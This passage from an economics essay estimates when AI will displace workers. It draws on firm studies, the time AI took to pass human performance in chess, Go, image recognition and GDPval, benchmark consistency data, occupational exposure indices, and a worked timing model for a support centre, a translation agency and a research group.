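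Hampole and colleagues found something similar across occupations. Food preparation workers had little direct exposure to AI, but their share of employment fell because their employers were less likely to adopt it and so grew more slowly. Among business, financial and engineering occupations, the worst affected lost nearly 2 percent of their employment share over five years. The most exposed high-paid jobs' share of employment fell within firms but rose slightly across all firms, because these jobs were more common at the firms that grew.

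### What would settle the question

None of these studies measures how much workers' output varied within a firm before it adopted AI. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) looks more closely at how firms work, but it measures layers of management and the use of rapid experiments, not differences between workers. Whether median-reliant firms adopted AI before top-reliant ones is therefore still unknown. Data on average salaries and job levels can't settle the question, because two firms with identical pay can differ greatly in how far their best workers outperform the rest.

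A proper test would begin with each worker's output for a year or so before adoption. Researchers could allow for luck by comparing the two halves of that period. If workers' output has a standard deviation of 30 percent in each half and a correlation of 0.5 between halves, the lasting differences between workers have a standard deviation of about 21 percent.

The test also needs a measure of what quality is worth to the firm:

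**steepness = percentage change in revenue ÷ percentage change in quality**

If work that is 10 percent better brings an agency that translates manuals 1 percent more revenue, the steepness is 0.1. If it brings an agency that translates legal documents 30 percent more, the steepness is 3. Researchers couldn't measure steepness just by comparing the revenue that good and bad workers bring in, because good workers often get the best clients. They would need firms that assign work to whoever is free, as the software company in the customer support study did. Where customers pay only for work above a fixed standard, researchers would also need to measure steepness close to the quality AI can reach.

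Finally, researchers would need to know when AI took over each piece of work and who did that work before. Leaving a vacancy unfilled because of AI would count as AI taking over the work. The date a firm bought AI isn't enough, because a top-reliant firm may at first use it only for routine work.

With these records, researchers could compare firms in the same occupation that had access to the same AI. They would have to adjust for pay, checking costs and the volume of work. The results could support quite different conclusions:

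| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Firms with low steepness replace workers earlier, starting with the weakest | Skill and the value of quality decide the order |
| Firms with high steepness adopt earlier but replace only routine tasks | Saving top workers' time matters more at first |
| Firms replace strong and weak workers together when AI becomes cheaper per unit | Cost matters more than skill |
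| Volume and checking costs predict the dates, and skill spread adds nothing | The kind of work matters more than who does it |

An AI supplier could improve the test by offering its system to a random half of interested firms a year before the rest. This would separate the effect of AI from the effect of the firms' plans to grow. Firms that differ in steepness could still differ in other ways, such as how demanding their customers are, so researchers would still have to check whether those differences explained the results.

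Outsourced call centres might be a good place to start because they already record each agent's output, and one company may serve many clients with similar software. Some clients pay a fixed price per call, while others could pay bonuses for satisfied customers, which would give researchers a direct measure of steepness. The company would have to share its contracts and staff records, and it might not want its clients or agents to see the results.

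## Forecasting displacement from worker skill

Until someone runs such a test, forecasters have to make do with rough figures for skill, AI progress and the habits of employers. The easiest step is turning a gap in skill into a length of time. In a high-complexity job, a worker at the 90th percentile produces about 62 points more than the median worker's 100. AI that improves by 10 points a year needs about six years to cover that gap, while AI that improves by 60 points a year needs one. In a low-complexity job the gap is 24 points, which takes nearly two and a half years at the slower rate and five months at the faster. (Both rates are illustrative.)

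At the faster rate, workers' skill rank would have little effect on the order in which employers replace them. An employer that reviews its staffing once a year might find that AI matches its median worker at one review and its best worker at the next. It would then have reason to replace both at once. The spread of skill among workers matters more if AI progresses slowly.

### How long AI took to pass people

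Computers took about 49 years to go from beginner level at chess to better than anyone alive, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The starting date is uncertain because it comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for placing a program at 800 on the Elo rating scale in 1957. The end date is better supported, since the program Rybka reached 2902 in 2006, while the highest-rated person, Garry Kasparov, had 2851. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't establish a higher rating.

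These ratings imply an average gain of 43 points a year. By 2020 the best program had reached 3558, a gain of 47 points a year since 2006, so programs kept improving at roughly the same pace as they passed the best people. Programs took so long to overtake people at chess partly because human skill ranges so widely, from beginners to world champions. Few employers have to choose between workers that far apart in skill. Professional level is about 2200, and at 43 points a year programs would have needed only 16 years to get from there to the human record of 2882.

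Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that AI took more than 30 years to cross that range, from some time before 1987 to 2017. The start date is a guess, because early Go programs rarely entered tournaments and so had no ratings.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a much shorter crossing in a contest to recognise what a photograph shows, with five guesses per image. Five untrained people got between 74 and 89 percent right, with a median of 81, and a program passed that median in 2012. In 2015 another program got 95.5 percent right, slightly more than the 94.9 percent scored by the better of two people who had trained for the task. The true crossing may have taken longer, since only two trained people were available for comparison.

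GDPval, a test from OpenAI, is closer to paid work. Professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks that take an expert an average of seven hours, and graders compare the AI's work with a professional's. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* reports the first scores, from 2025, as 12.4 percent for GPT-4o, 38.8 percent for GPT-5 and 47.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.1. By April 2026, GPT‑5.5 had scored 84.9 percent, counting ties as well as wins, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). TechRadar describes the 2025 scores as outright wins, but they appear to include ties too.

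| Task | Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best person, 2006 | 49 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best person, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| Image classification | Median of five untrained people, 2012 | Better of two trained people, 2015 | 3 years |
| GDPval | Wins or ties 12% of comparisons (GPT-4o, May 2024) | Wins or ties 85% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | 2 years |

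We can convert the GDPval scores to the scale used for workers. If the AI's work never varied in quality, a score of 84.9 percent would place it at about the 85th percentile of the professionals' work. In a job with a skill spread of 48 percent, the AI would then have gone from 45 to 150 in 23 months, or about 55 points a year, which is close to the faster of the two illustrative rates.

The figure is probably too high for most jobs, because a tie counts as much as a win and every task comes with a clear brief. One professional's work also varies from task to task, so the work that graders see varies more than workers' skill does. The test also can't track progress much further. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead reported an Elo score on a variant of GDPval. On the usual Elo scale, the new model's 254-point lead implies that it would beat GPT-5.5 in about 81 percent of comparisons,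 but the lead doesn't show how either model compares with professionals.

The skill spread is about 2.5 times as wide in a complex job as in a simple one, while the longest crossing in the table took roughly 25 times as long as the shortest. The comparison is loose because the crossings cover different ranges of ability. Even so, a forecaster who measures the skill spread perfectly but misjudges the speed of progress could be wrong by decades.

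### Hard problems before routine jobs

The conversion into years also assumes that AI masters the least skilled work in an occupation first and then moves up. In theoretical physics, it seems to have mastered much of the difficult work first. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right without hints, though it could search the web and run programs. Running the whole set cost $116, or $2.33 per problem.

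When the specialists checked several of Astra's answers that had looked wrong, they found mistakes in their own solutions. Astra's only real failure was on a problem that asked for an equation to fit a given curve and involved some wordplay. Each agent attempted the set only once, so Astra's true success rate could be as low as about 90 percent.

These calculations suited AI because each had a definite question and a numerical answer. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches such a calculation only late in a project, after choosing a theory, finding a worthwhile question and making it solvable. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem, and they propose problems that are mostly about dull details. At the time, agents had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. These are impressions rather than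 measurements, but they show a difference within the same scientists' work. AI became very good at the calculations, which are easy to specify and check, but lagged at choosing and formulating problems, which is harder to specify and check.

Mathematics fits the same pattern. AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carried a million-dollar prize, and proved the Riemann hypothesis, while companies still employ people to answer billing questions. A conjecture specifies exactly what someone has to prove, and software can check a formal proof line by line. Automated checking also helps developers train a model, since a computer can grade millions of attempts.

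Test scores for a single model show a similar contrast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, but 59.3 percent on long professional workflows in 55 fields and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, another test of professional work. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because each test's designers choose its difficulty. Performance on professional work may also not lag for long, since the previous model scored only 18.1 percent on AutomationBench.

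Even among tasks that need no expertise, the order of difficulty for AI is clearly different from the order for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used questions such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. People did best on questions about images and worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures, while AI models did the reverse. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. However, people and models answered partly different sets of questions, and all the questions came from attempts to trip up AI.

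Counting mugs in pictures is also a problem for the idea that clear specification and low checking costs decide the order of replacement. Models made many of their mistakes on this task, even though the question is clear and anyone can check the answer at a glance. A person still has to do the checking, however, which is expensive for a firm with a million pictures. Checking cost and clarity probably predict the order of replacement better than skill rank does, but weaknesses in particular abilities, such as vision, can outweigh both.

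### Best performance and consistency

A model that can do a task may sometimes fail at it. Kelly and colleagues measured this inconsistency with 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in each group test the same ability with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model given four attempts at each question in a group would get at least one of the sixteen right, and how often it would get all sixteen right.

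| Model | Right on a single try | At least one of sixteen right | All sixteen right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

The first and last models are less than 7 points apart on a single try, but 29 points apart when every answer has to be right. If mistakes fell at random, the scores in the last column would be lower, at about 70 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 23 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. They are higher because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same few questions.

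An employer who wanted to send the questions AI gets wrong to a person would have to find them one at a time. Failing one question hardly predicted failing the others in its group, and most groups with any failure had only one. More computation before answering helped a good deal with text and symbols but little with images, and errors of visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers.

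These figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Individual people answered only 90.8 percent of the 136 remaining original questions correctly, even though the researchers had already dropped any question that fewer than three out of four people solved. Nobody gave people the sixteen-attempt test, so an employer comparing AI with a support agent at the end of a long shift cannot assume that the agent would pass it.

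Consistency matters most to firms that sell work in volume without reading all of it. If a support centre handles 10,000 contacts a day and its AI answers 97.8 percent of them correctly, 220 customers a day get a wrong answer. Most median-reliant firms sell work this way, although a translation agency needs less consistency for manuals than for contracts.

A research group that can easily check results can often use the best of a model's attempts. If an agent solves a problem a quarter of the time, ten independent attempts have a 94 percent chance of including at least one success. Trial law is also top-reliant, but a lawyer gets one attempt in front of a jury, so a firm that wanted AI to do her job would need both high quality and consistency.

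### Why exposure scores give no dates

In 2013, two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, made the best-known attempt to rank occupations by their risk of computerisation. They estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two. They judged 70 occupations by hand, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to the rest, based on nine characteristics that they thought made work hard to computerise.

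In *The atomic structure of work*, Gao and Huang (2026) compare Frey and Osborne's ranking with more recent ones. They had language models break 1,961 standard work activities into 15,817 small steps, then grouped the steps by wording. On Frey and Osborne's scores, physical work with tools had the highest average risk, at 0.70, and planning and design had the lowest, at 0.29. On Gao and Huang's 2026 index, physical work with tools scores 0.06 and planning and design scores 0.50.

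The reversal is partly due to different definitions, because Frey and Osborne included mobile robots and the newer scores mostly cover generative AI. It also appears only at the extremes. Across all occupations, the old and new rankings are almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.08. But someone who took the 2013 ranking as career advice would have moved from physical work towards the desk jobs that now score highest.

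Gao and Huang express the reason in a formula, which in words is

**exposure = sum over kinds of work of (share of the job × AI's ability × employers' tolerance of risk)**

The share of each kind of work in a job changes slowly, while ability and tolerance can change quickly. Take a job that is 80 percent language work and 20 percent physical work. If ability times tolerance is 0.1 for language work and 0.5 for physical work, the job's exposure is 0.18. If new models raise the language figure to 0.6 and disappointing results from robots lower the physical figure to 0.1, exposure rises to 0.50, even though the job is the same. An exposure score records ability and tolerance at one moment. To predict when a worker will be displaced, a forecaster would also need to know how fast both will change, what the worker costs, what checking costs and how long the employer takes to act.

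Frey and Osborne's scores had some value in predicting employment growth. Gao and Huang cite a 2021 study by Georgieff and Milanez, which found that employment in the occupations at highest risk grew over the following decade, but more slowly than in those at low risk. This growth refutes the reading of the 47 percent as a forecast of unemployment, but it doesn't refute Frey and Osborne, who were estimating what computers could do rather than how many people would lose their jobs.

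### Forecasts with dates

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years.

A year and a half later, in November 2026, US unemployment was 4.0 percent, HRD America reported. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so even a 10 percent rate would require another 10 million unemployed. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. If all of those people were still unemployed, they would add about 0.12 percentage points to the unemployment rate. Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the earlier trend would imply.

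The layoff count could be too high, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because it leaves out other forms of displacement, such as unfilled vacancies. Payroll records show a 19 percent shortfall among the youngest workers in exposed occupations. That is in the direction Amodei predicted for entry-level jobs but well below the half he forecast, and AI may not have caused all of it. His forecast runs to May 2030, and so far the part about entry-level work looks much more accurate than the part about unemployment.

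Forecasts of AI progress, by contrast, have mostly been too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions. AI experts came closer but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd had predicted a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of the year, and models reached 94 percent by September.

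A forecaster who got both of those right could still have greatly overestimated unemployment. AI can outperform people on a test years before employers benefit from replacing them, and it can generate a lot of revenue by helping people who keep their jobs. But Todd's results are a good reason not to treat 4.0 percent unemployment as a sign that displacement will stay small. If AI's abilities keep arriving sooner than expected, the remaining delay comes from checking, reorganisation and hiring, which could also change quickly.

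### A forecast for three employers

We can put these delays into one calculation for a support centre, a translation agency and a research group. In each, the median worker produces 100 and costs 60, running the AI costs 5, and AI improves by 20 points a year. By the threshold inequality, the AI's quality has to reach the worker's output minus the wage plus the AI's costs, so

**years until replacement = (quality AI needs − quality AI has now) ÷ yearly improvement + delay from hiring and contracts**

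If AI is already good enough, the first part is zero. The delay is the time the employer takes to move half of the work to AI once replacement becomes profitable. The inputs are illustrative, and each has a range in brackets.

| Input | Support centre | Translation agency | Research group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI quality now | 60 (45–75) | 80 (70–90) | 50 (30–70) |
| Cost of checking and errors | 30 (15–60) | 55 (15–80) | 65 (25–95) |
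| Skill spread | 19 (15–25) | 32 (25–40) | 48 (40–60) |
| Hiring friction, in years | 0.75 (0.5–1.5) | 0.1 (0–0.5) | 3 (1–6) |

If the support centre only stops hiring, its usual yearly turnover of 60 percent will halve its staff in about nine months. The agency uses freelancers, so it can halve its workforce in about five weeks. About a fifth of the research group's staff leave each year, so without hiring, half would be gone after three years. AI quality means how well AI would do the researchers' whole job, including choosing what to study, so it is low despite the physics results.

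The next table gives the years until a median worker is replaced, as one input at a time varies across its range. The last two rows do the same for a worker at the 90th percentile who earns the same wage.

| What changes | Support centre | Translation agency | Research group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| AI quality now | 0.8–2.3 | 0.6–1.6 | 5.0–7.0 |
| Cost of checking and errors | 0.8–3.0 | 0.1–2.4 | 4.0–7.5 |
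| Hiring friction | 1.3–2.3 | 1.0–1.5 | 4.0–9.0 |
| 90th-percentile worker | 2.7 | 3.2 | 9.1 |
| 90th-percentile worker, skill spread | 2.5–3.1 | 2.7–3.7 | 8.6–9.8 |

The agency comes first in the basic case, mainly because it can stop using freelancers quickly. Checking costs can easily put the support centre ahead. If the agency mostly translates manuals that clients accept unread, replacement already saves money and takes only the five weeks. If it mostly translates contracts, replacement takes 2.4 years, almost a year longer than at the support centre. A change in AI quality can also reverse the order, though by a smaller margin at the agency's end of the range.

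Skill spread affects how long the best workers keep their jobs, but not when AI replaces the median worker. The agency starts replacing people before the support centre does, but takes longer to replace its best workers because they are further above the median. This assumes that everyone earns the same wage. If pay is proportional to output, AI replaces the best translators after about 1.9 years instead of 3.2.

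Over a wide range, the speed of AI progress strongly affects when workers are displaced but not the order in which it happens. If AI improves by 10 points a year, the median workers at the agency, the support centre and the research group are displaced after 2.1, 2.3 and 9 years. At 60 points a year, they are displaced after about 5 months, 1 year and 4 years. The research group's time falls by only a little more than half, even though progress is six times faster, because hiring friction accounts for three years of it.

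No single change within these ranges moves the research group out of last place. But if AI is already at 70, checking costs only 25 and the delay is one year, replacement takes one year, which is less than it takes at either of the other employers in the basic case. A research group that hires on short contracts and produces results a computer can verify could therefore replace its researchers before an ordinary support centre replaces its agents.
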